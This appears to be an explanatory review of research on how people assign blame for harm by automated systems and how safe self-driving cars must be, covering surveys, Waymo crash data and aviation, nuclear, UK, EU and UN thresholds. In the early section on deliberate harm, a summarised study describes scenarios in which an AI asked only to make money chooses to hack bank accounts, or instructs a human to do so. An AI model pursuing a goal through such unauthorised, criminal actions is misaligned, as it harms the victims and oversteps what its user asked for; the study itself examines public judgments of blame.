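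*完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of responsibility for crashes of fully automated vehicles, found that participants in China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car, though they did not think the occupants had more control over the driving.

### Deliberate harm and the developer's share

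*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines blame for a crime, whereas the road accidents above are mostly mistakes or bad luck. A user gives an AI system an instruction, and the system steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50.

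The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare how much blame the AI and the human receive for the same act.

| Act | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the other to hack bank accounts | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacking the accounts on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asking the other to make money, without mentioning hacking | 49.7 | 25.9 |
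| Choosing to hack after a request to make money | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed the human more in every case, by 20 to 40 points. The researchers recruited the groups for the two versions separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised, but the gaps are much larger than those in the road accidents and run in the opposite direction. Stojilović and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with blame rising by 12 points for the human driver and 6 for the car when participants learned that a crash was intentional. This is hard to reconcile with the betrayal account. A deliberate wrong is the clearest kind of betrayal, so if people blamed machines more because they felt betrayed by them, the extra blame should be greatest in these cases.

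In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer. In the version with the malicious user, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the innocent request, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses. The developer received about 78 points in the first version and 82 in the second, and the AI received 54 and 73. People evidently attribute much of the responsibility to the developer, even though it is further from the harm than the AI that did the hacking. Including the developer lowered ratings of the user, especially when the request was innocent, but hardly affected ratings of the AI.

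Oddly, people rated a developer who ignored a known danger about the same as one who never looked for it. They may regard skipping the tests as equally reckless. But the user's behaviour also differed between the versions, and the malicious user in the first version may have drawn attention away from the developer.

Assigning part of the fault to an AI system creates a practical problem, because the system cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies this problem with mock jurors, who first divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI, and then divide it again after learning that the AI is not a legal person. How they redistribute the AI's share affects how much of the loss the victim bears. For example, a juror might initially assign 20% to the victim, 20% to the user, 30% to the company and 30% to the AI. If the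 juror removes the AI and scales up the other shares in proportion, the victim's share rises to 29%. If the AI's share all goes to the company, the company's share rises to 60% and the victim's stays at 20%.

### Where broken trust could matter

Broken trust could explain the judges' higher awards, since damages for pain and suffering might reasonably include the distress of having been let down. The awards cannot reflect "deep pockets", a tendency to charge more to defendants who can afford it, because the same company was paying in both versions. But the pedestrian had not hired the taxi, and the materials contained no promise of greater safety. A judge who believed that the two kinds of car had similar accident rates therefore had no obvious broken promise to react to. If a judge instead assumed that a self-driving car ought to do better, that higher expectation could produce the same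 award without any sense of betrayal.

Broken trust could also explain why companies and developers receive so much blame, since they can make commitments and break them. But a company that replaces its drivers with software has taken over the job of driving, so people have reason to hold it responsible whether or not they ever trusted it. In the supermarket story, some of the blame may reflect ability to pay, since the machine's side included a manufacturer and the human's side was a single employee.

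The other results point more clearly to expectations, foreseeability and control. People blame a computer for reacting too slowly, a human for missing an obvious warning, and a human teammate for not overruling an AI. Calling each of these a breach of trust would make the phrase cover any failure to do what others expected.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare machines whose makers promised different things. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe such a comparison from Koehler and Gershoff's work on safety products. Students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator did. The experiments on driverless cars described here did not vary the promise in this way. The Korean study varies whether the car has an infrared camera and whether it avoids accidents better than a human, so its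 results should show how much of the extra blame higher expectations explain.

Chu and colleagues point out that holding machines to a stricter standard than humans may reflect reasonable caution about a new technology, or usefully push its makers to improve it. If glare causes one taxi's software to miss a pedestrian, the same could happen in every taxi that runs that software, whereas one driver's lapse is weak evidence about other drivers. That could justify a closer investigation or a larger incentive to fix the fault, but the pedestrian's broken leg is equally severe in either case.

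## How much safer than humans people want autonomous systems to be

Regulators have to decide in advance how many accidents to allow from autonomous systems. Researchers have studied what the public would tolerate mainly by asking about self-driving cars. The best-known estimate, from surveys in China and South Korea, is that people want these cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Robotaxis in American cities already seem to meet this standard for crashes that injure people, but only about a fifth of Americans who have never ridden in a self-driving car say they would feel comfortable riding in one alone.

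The safety factor is how many times safer than a human an autonomous system must be to count as acceptable. Some researchers instead give the share of accidents that a system would eliminate. A system with a safety factor of k has 1/k as many accidents as humans do, so

share of accidents eliminated = 1 − 1/k

A car that is 4 times as safe as human drivers has 75% fewer accidents, one that is 5 times as safe has 80% fewer, and one that is 10 times as safe has 90% fewer. A car that has 10% fewer accidents than human drivers is only 1.11 times as safe.

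### Asking people or observing them

One way to find an acceptable level of risk, called revealed preference, is to look at the risks people already take. Chauncey Starr (1969) assumed that society has roughly balanced the risks and benefits of its existing technologies. A new technology is then acceptable if it is no riskier than existing ones with similar benefits. By this standard, self-driving cars would become acceptable once they were as safe as human drivers.

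The alternative, called expressed preference, is to ask people, as Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) did. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent prefer this method for a technology that few people have used, because there is little behaviour to observe.

Surveys and behaviour suggest different levels of acceptable risk even for ordinary cars. In surveys by Fischhoff and later researchers, people said that the risk from motor vehicles would have to be five to eight times lower to be acceptable, yet most of them presumably kept using cars. Many people have no other way to get to work, so their behaviour may overstate the risk they find acceptable. Survey answers may understate it, because people can call a risk unacceptable without having to give up driving.

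### Where "four to five" comes from

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China, randomly assigning them to answer about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Respondents read statistics on road deaths and then judged risks ranging from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. They rated each risk as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The acceptance rate is the share who chose one of the last two.

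Each tenfold fall in risk raised the acceptance rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is a logarithmic relationship:

A = a − c × log f

Here A is the acceptance rate, f is the yearly risk of death, and a and c are numbers the researchers fitted separately for each kind of vehicle. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in acceptance rates. The researchers then used it to calculate the risk that would produce a given acceptance rate. By this calculation, half of the respondents would accept a risk of 2.1 in a million for human-driven vehicles and 0.5 in a million for self-driving ones, a ratio of 4.2. The average ratio for acceptance rates between 30% and 80% was 4.7.

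Respondents in the survey did not compare the two kinds of vehicle or name a multiple. This kept them from simply picking a round number, but the factor therefore compares two stated limits rather than self-driving cars with actual human driving. The table shows how much those comparisons differ. The Korean figures come from the later survey by Liu, Wang and Vincent.

| Deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
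|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |
| Limit that half accepted, human-driven vehicles | 2.1 | 10 |
| Limit that half accepted, self-driving vehicles | 0.5 | 2.2 |

If self-driving cars were five times as safe as China's current traffic, they would still kill about 38 people per million each year, 75 times the limit that half of the Chinese respondents accepted. Meeting that limit would require a safety factor of 376, and meeting the Korean limit would require a factor of almost 40.

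Liu, Yang and Xu proposed two safety criteria for self-driving cars. A "tolerable" car is four to five times as safe as a human driver. A "broadly acceptable" one reduces current traffic risk about a hundredfold, to a level Insurance Journal (2018) compares to that of rail and commercial aviation.

The ratio is probably more reliable than the limits themselves. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and some may have judged each risk mainly by how it compared with the others on the list. This would distort the limits for both kinds of vehicle, but much of the distortion would cancel out in the ratio. However, respondents asked about human-driven cars may have hesitated to call a risk unacceptable because they depend on those cars, while those asked about autonomous cars had nothing to lose by rejecting a car they had never used. That could raise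 the safety factor even if respondents considered the two risks equally bad.

### Trust and fear

Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and compared 549 new responses with the original Chinese ones. The average safety factor for deaths was 5.5 in South Korea, slightly above the "four to five" range. For injuries, the factor was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

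They also tried to explain why people accept less risk from a machine. They asked 292 Chinese students and 273 Korean students to imagine taking a taxi with either a human driver or a self-driving system, and told them the taxi was as safe as the average human driver. Another 120 Korean students read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table gives the average Korean ratings, on scales from 1 to 10.

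| Rating | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Acceptability of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

When the two taxis were equally safe, the students found the risk from the self-driving one less acceptable. The researchers conclude that lower trust explains this and that fear does not. In their statistical model, trust accounts for 0.22 points of the 0.56-point difference among the Korean students. Fear accounts for 0.09 points, though its effect could easily be zero, and the remaining 0.25 points are unexplained. The Chinese results were similar, with trust accounting for 0.48 points of a difference of about 0.73. But the students answered all the questions in one sitting, so some may have reported low trust because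 they already disliked the risk.

Fear mattered much more for whether they would ride. It accounted for 1.19 points of the 1.48-point difference in willingness to ride, and trust for 0.39. (These add up to slightly more than the total because the model estimates a small opposite effect for everything else.) Rating a risk as acceptable is more like giving an opinion about policy than deciding whether to ride, so people may approve of robotaxis on the roads but be too frightened to use one.

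A self-driving taxi five times as safe as the human driver matched the driver on acceptability, and the remaining difference in willingness to ride was not significant. This is consistent with people wanting the taxi to be about five times as safe, but the researchers did not test factors of two, three or ten. They also compared the new group with the earlier students who had read about a human driver, instead of assigning everyone at random. People still feared the self-driving taxi much more than the human driver, even though its risk was 80% lower. This could happen if part of the unease does not depend on the odds, like the fixed loss K in the smoke-alarm example.

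### Drivers who think they are better than average

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports similarly high demands and examines another possible reason for them, the better-than-average effect. This is most people's tendency to believe they are better than average at something. Drivers who believe they are safer than average have a reason to reject a car that is only slightly safer than the average human.

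Their three studies had 4,566 participants in total. In the first, a nationally representative survey, 1,745 Americans stated how many accidents a self-driving car or a human ride-share driver would have to avoid before they would accept a ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove like them, and the median answer was 66%. Someone who gives that answer expects to have 34 accidents for every 100 that average drivers have, while the 10% safer car would have 90, so by their own estimate, switching to the car would nearly triple their risk.

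Bonnefon reports in *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* that 93% of participants thought they were at least 10% safer than average. Most people can be safer than the mean if a small number of dangerous drivers cause many of the accidents, so these participants were not necessarily wrong. The second study avoided this problem by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many participants must have overestimated themselves.

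In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from self-driving cars. The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether higher self-ratings caused the stricter demands. The researchers told half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, which lowered their average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not fall detectably. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for strict demands on machines. Some of the correlation in the surveys may have come from people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale.

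The third study also shows more clearly how much of the demand is specific to machines. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%, a difference of 11 percentile points. They wanted well above average safety even from a human driving them. These percentiles cannot be converted into a safety factor without knowing how accident rates vary among drivers.

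Some people also require much less safety from self-driving cars than the average respondent does. In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it was among the least safe drivers in the country, and only one said the same about a human driver.

### What is left for betrayal aversion

Shariff and colleagues call the machine's additional hurdle algorithm aversion, but this describes the gap rather than explaining it. Betrayal aversion could be one of the causes. To see how large it would have to be, let L again be the loss from an ordinary death and B the betrayal cost, and suppose that B applies only to deaths caused by a self-driving car. If the risks are p_m with the machine and p_h with the human, a passenger is indifferent when

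p_m × (L + B) = p_h × L

The safety factor is p_h / p_m, so

k = 1 + B/L

If betrayal aversion were the only cause, a factor of four to five would mean that B is three to four times L. The trust games suggest that B is roughly 0.1 to 0.33 times the material stake, which would produce a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. The smoke-alarm choices would imply a factor above 100. Neither setting is much like a taxi ride, and the range is too wide to be much use. The formula also ignores breaches of trust by human drivers, such as texting at the wheel. If it included them, betrayal aversion would explain less of the gap.

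Like the blame experiments, these studies did not vary what the carmaker had promised, so they do not isolate betrayal aversion. Doubt about the stated odds is at least as good an explanation. The students read that the self-driving taxi was as safe as an average driver but trusted its driving less, so many probably did not believe the figure. Their low trust also makes betrayal a less natural explanation, since people who expect little from a machine have less trust for it to break. Liu, Wang and Vincent also cite the newness of self-driving and passengers' lack of control as reasons.

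Advocates often promised that self-driving cars would eliminate up to 94% of road deaths. That figure assumes that every crash involving human error would disappear and that the cars would cause no new kinds of crash. Citing betrayal aversion, Shariff and colleagues suspect that such promises make the inevitable deaths feel like a betrayal, and they suggest that companies advertise convenience more. Their studies did not test either idea.

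Some objections to automated vehicles are not about crashes. UC San Diego describes research in which Americans also judged the vehicles by their effect on jobs and by who would benefit. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that job losses were Britons' greatest fear about driverless cars. A survey that asks how safe a car must be before people would ride in it may count these objections as demands for safety.

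Applying the four-to-five factor to other autonomous systems would require separate evidence. Researchers have found algorithm aversion in medical diagnosis too, but diagnostic errors differ from road deaths in kind and frequency, and hospitals often do not know how many errors their doctors make. For a general-purpose software agent, even the unit of harm is unclear, because the harm could range from a deleted file to a leaked customer database.

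### The robotaxi record

Driverless taxis are now common enough that these stated demands can be compared with a safety record. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is an 82% reduction, or a safety factor of 5.6. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, a factor of nearly 20.

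On these figures, Waymo exceeds the safety factors that respondents in China and South Korea implied for injuries. The result for serious crashes is less precise because it is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the roughly 58 the company would have expected from human drivers. Deaths are rarer still. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that reliably measuring the relative safety of self-driving cars could take billions of miles.

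Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for injuries by assuming that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, since many people don't report minor crashes. Without this assumption, the safety factor for injuries would be about 3.8. Some adjustment is reasonable because robotaxi companies must report every injury crash, but the right size may vary between cities. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

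Other data also suggest that Waymo's cars are fairly safe. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of their most serious crashes in 2025. In the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving software error. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes the 201 collisions that Waymo reported to California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. That is 6.0 per million miles, counting even slight contact. The total fell from 291 in the previous quarter, although the cars drove 18% more miles. All of these figures are for Waymo, and its competitors may be more or less safe.

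### Who rides and who trusts

Waymo was serving 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In California alone, it completed about 1.5 million rides that month, 50% more than a year earlier. These passengers evidently find the risk acceptable, but they are a minority. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that 7% of 8,567 adults surveyed nationwide in February and March 2026 had ridden in a self-driving car. Of those who had, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of the other respondents.

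*Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 811 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area who had encountered self-driving cars as passengers, pedestrians, cyclists or drivers, and found that 61% trusted the cars to be safe. The paper contrasts this with a national figure of 13% from a 2025 American Automobile Association (AAA) survey of 888 adults. Experience with the cars may reassure people, or people who are already comfortable with them may be the ones who try them.

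Nearly half of the sample had been robotaxi passengers, so the 61% is not an estimate for the Bay Area as a whole. Trust was 82% among passengers and 43% to 45% among people who had not chosen to ride. Even 43% is over three times the national figure. The people who had not ridden may have gained confidence from seeing the cars every day, or the Bay Area may attract people who like new technology.

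Passengers were also less worried about malfunctions than pedestrians and cyclists (45% against 63%), but equally worried about unpredictable human behaviour. If passengers were just more relaxed about traffic, they should have been less worried about both. This difference makes it somewhat more likely that riding changes people's minds, but only a survey of the same people before and after their first ride could establish that.

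Living near robotaxis evidently does not make most people trust them. Los Angeles has one of Waymo's largest services, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had recently used a driverless taxi and that most doubted their safety. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found similar unease in Britain, where 73% were uncomfortable with driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners were also uncomfortable, though they tended to expect such cars to become as safe as human-driven ones. Matching human safety would apparently not be enough to make many of them comfortable, as the expressed-preference surveys would predict.

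### Opinion after crashes

The clearest evidence that a crash can change opinion comes from 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shariff and colleagues report that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. They attribute the rise partly to this death and to fatal crashes of Teslas using driver-assistance software.

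Opinion is harder to link to particular incidents in 2025 and 2026 because the main polls are too infrequent. Kelley Blue Book reports that the share of respondents in AAA's surveys who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. With fewer than 900 respondents, a four-point change may be partly due to chance. Over a longer period, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis declined while comfort with automated trains and subways rose, so the decline was not a reaction against automation in general. Opinion may since have improved. Broderick (October 2026) reported in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans were warming to robotaxis.

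Ridership figures are published more often than polls. In May 2026, Waymo stopped its freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones, and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, then reached 357,000 in September after freeway service resumed. Hubbard links the dip to the loss of freeway routes. Passengers would probably not have returned so quickly if fear had been the main cause.

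In November, three Waymo cars entered another closed work zone, and a day later one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California, less forgiving than the passengers, then barred the company from its freeways and called the company's operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Waymo, the work zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The ban can be explained without betrayal aversion, because the cars had repeated a dangerous mistake after the company had tried to correct it, and the company's favourable safety comparison does not cover freeways.

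## The risk thresholds regulators and developers use

Regulators write risk thresholds in different forms, so a company can pass one safety test and fail another. Some set a maximum accident rate, some compare a machine with what it replaces, and others ask whether it behaves as a competent person would. The thresholds also differ in whether they count harm from a trusted machine as worse than equal harm from another cause.

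### Absolute rates

Aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft's own systems may cause an accident. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the objective for all systems together as less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers assume that about 100 different failures in a large aircraft could each cause a fatal accident, so they divide the total by 100:

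10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Each of these failures may therefore happen at most once in a billion flight hours. European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure by flying one aircraft. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is badly wrong if one cause, such as a fire, can disable both. US rules therefore also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives guidance on these rules in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply.

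The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals as a fraction of the risks people already face. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, a plant should add no more than 5 in 10 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The goals are policy, not regulation, but the Commission told its staff in 1990 to use them to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC 1998).

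Neither threshold is explicitly based on trust. Aviation regulators did set an allowance for product failures separate from pilot error and weather, but they derived it from the accident record of the time, in which aircraft systems caused about a tenth of serious accidents. The nuclear goals are much stricter than the limits on most everyday dangers. Betrayal aversion could be one reason, but so could fear of radiation, the possibility of a mass disaster, and the fact that people living near the plants never agreed to the risk.

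### Bands of tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses two risk limits. Its 2001 guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, an organisation must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, which means adopting any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

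Suppose a company's delivery robots expose 10,000 residents to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 each. This risk is in the middle band and amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year. A better sensor would halve the risk, preventing one death every 20 years on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor is worth £100,000 a year. The company would have to fit it if it cost that much, and probably if it cost £200,000 a year, but not if it cost £10 million a year.

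A regulator could account for betrayal aversion in this calculation by placing a higher value on preventing certain deaths. The 2001 guidance did this for cancer, valuing the prevention of a cancer death at twice the usual figure on the grounds that people would pay more to avoid one. It made no such adjustment for broken trust. Its tenfold difference between the risk limits for workers and the public has more to do with consent, since workers choose their jobs and earn wages for them.

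### Positive risk balance

Positive risk balance is the requirement that a system cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 called it unjustifiable to license automated vehicles unless they promised "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Some analysts use a weaker version that requires only that the system be no worse.

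This form gives betrayal no weight, so B is zero in the earlier formula. A death caused by faulty software cancels out one avoided death that a drunk operator would have caused.

Comparing the safety of robotaxis and human drivers is difficult because their cars and driving conditions differ. The typical human-driven car is older, has fewer safety features, and is driven through snow and on dangerous rural roads, while a robotaxi may be new and restricted to city streets in fair weather. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The choice of roads could therefore create or hide a difference as large as the safety factor of four to five from the public surveys.

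Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which another safety feature hides the harm done by the automation. In a hypothetical example, ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, automatic emergency braking reduces this to 80, and adding a computer driver raises it to 90. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 10% improvement, although its customers would be safer driving themselves with automatic braking. Something similar may have happened with one driver-assistance feature. In one analysis, estimated crash rates were 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

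Deaths are also so rare that estimating a fleet's death rate takes a long time. Koopman and Widen give a rate of about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, there is 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show that it beats the American rate, and 576 million to show that it beats the British rate. A software update could make the earlier miles a poor guide to the later ones. The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, but a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once.

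### The careful and competent driver

Another approach compares the machine with a person who does the job properly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. British law already defines careless driving in nearly the same words, as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

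The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents thought it too low for a machine. Industry respondents to a later call for evidence replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or knew how to measure one.

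The British government considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive too late for officials deciding whether to authorise a new vehicle. The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

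This standard comes closest of all the forms to treating a breach of trust as a separate wrong. A car that kills somebody by running a red light has failed the standard, even if its fleet has saved a hundred other people. On Hawley's account of trust, the company has plausibly also broken a commitment. Members of the public in government workshops also described careful driving by how people behave, not how often they crash. But the standard is no stricter for machines than for people, so it does not reflect any additional dislike of being harmed by a machine.

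### The rules for automated vehicles in late 2026

Current vehicle rules combine several of these forms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. This requirement is the weaker version of positive risk balance. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, considering accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

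A footnote suggests an absolute rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average speed of 20 miles an hour, this is one death per 200 million miles, close to the British average and nearly three times as safe as the American one. The aviation objective uses the same number but counts accidents, each of which could kill hundreds of people.

The EU has also limited most such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. If 1,500 cars drove ten hours a day, they would cover about 5.5 million hours a year and, at the suggested rate, kill roughly one person every two years. The fleet would need more than five years without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the rate. Regulators therefore depend on other evidence, including physical tests. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides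 the pedestrian, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

Under EU rules, a self-driving car may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritise its occupants' protection over that of people outside it. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), removes the registration limit for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path. Such a strict rule is feasible in a car park because the car can usually avoid a collision by stopping.

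In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is a general concept rather than a fixed test, and the UNECE's proposed guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without presuming that any one method is best. According to session reports published with the UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audits of the manufacturer, monitoring on the road, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The driving system also may not rely on software that modifies itself as it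 learns on the road, according to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

These rules do not yet bind anyone. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries in the relevant treaty six months to object to the regulation, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Countries outside the treaty, such as Canada, must write the standard into their own law. Britain's consultation closed in September, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

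The United States has no comparable federal approval stage. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The EU uses nearly the same phrase, "unreasonable risk", but the meaning differs because a US recall depends on finding a particular defect, not on comparing overall risk. California also requires a permit, which it can restrict or suspend. The state may act on dangerous behaviour even when nobody has been hurt, as the freeway ban shows.

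### Koopman's case against net risk

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, regards positive risk balance as necessary but far from sufficient. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would still be outraged, even though the net risk is 75% lower.

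The example is deliberately extreme, but it combines two realistic problems. One is that automation may shift risk onto a particular group. In another of Koopman's scenarios, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk while pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600, still far below the current total for all road users. Pedestrians would face more danger while passengers became safer, which is hard to defend as fair.

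The other problem is careless driving. Robotaxis have blocked fire engines, passed stopped school buses and driven into floodwater. Koopman counts these as safety failures even when nobody is hurt, because they show a pattern the company could have corrected.

Koopman also objects to leaving out crashes that were somebody else's fault. Suppose a human driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. The human is to blame, but the robotaxi may have failed to stop even though it detected the other car in time. Koopman would judge the robotaxi by whether a skilled, defensive driver could have avoided the crash.

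A recall system can also miss dangerous driving that has no single fault to repair. If a city's robotaxis all drove like average 18-year-olds, for example, they might crash far more often than its present drivers. Koopman therefore proposes a set of constraints and would require a vehicle to meet all of them, so exceeding one would not make up for failing another. The table matches them with the closest current or draft provisions.

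| Koopman's constraint | Closest provision |
|---|---|
| No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles | EU definition of unreasonable risk |
| Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver | UN and UK competent-driver standards |
| No substantial increase in risk for an identifiable group | UK draft principle on improving safety for all |
| No unresolved defects that would justify a recall | US recall law |
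| Obeys road rules unless there is a good reason not to | EU and UK duties to follow traffic law |
| No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence | California's power to suspend permits |
| Conforms to industry safety standards | UN audits of safety management, in part |
| Does not increase deaths from transport as a whole | UK aim of safer roads overall, in part |

Regulators have accepted much of the list, though no single jurisdiction applies all of it. Under the British draft, which is the most explicit about groups, officials are to consider whether a vehicle disproportionately increases the risk to any group. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, likewise warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

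The last constraint is the most debatable. Cheap robotaxis could increase deaths by drawing people away from trains or by encouraging extra trips. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay points out that the extra trips also have value, and that society does not enforce a 40 mph limit on motorways even though it would save lives.

### The industry's reply

Developers and their supporters reply that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Suppose automated cars are 20% safer than human drivers and could cover a tenth of American driving. With 40,000 road deaths a year, each year of delay would result in about 800 avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that popularised the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10% safer, rather than waiting for them to be perfect. A regulator who responds to public anger may save fewer lives, because the victims of robotaxis appear in the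 news while nobody can identify the people who would die because of a delay.

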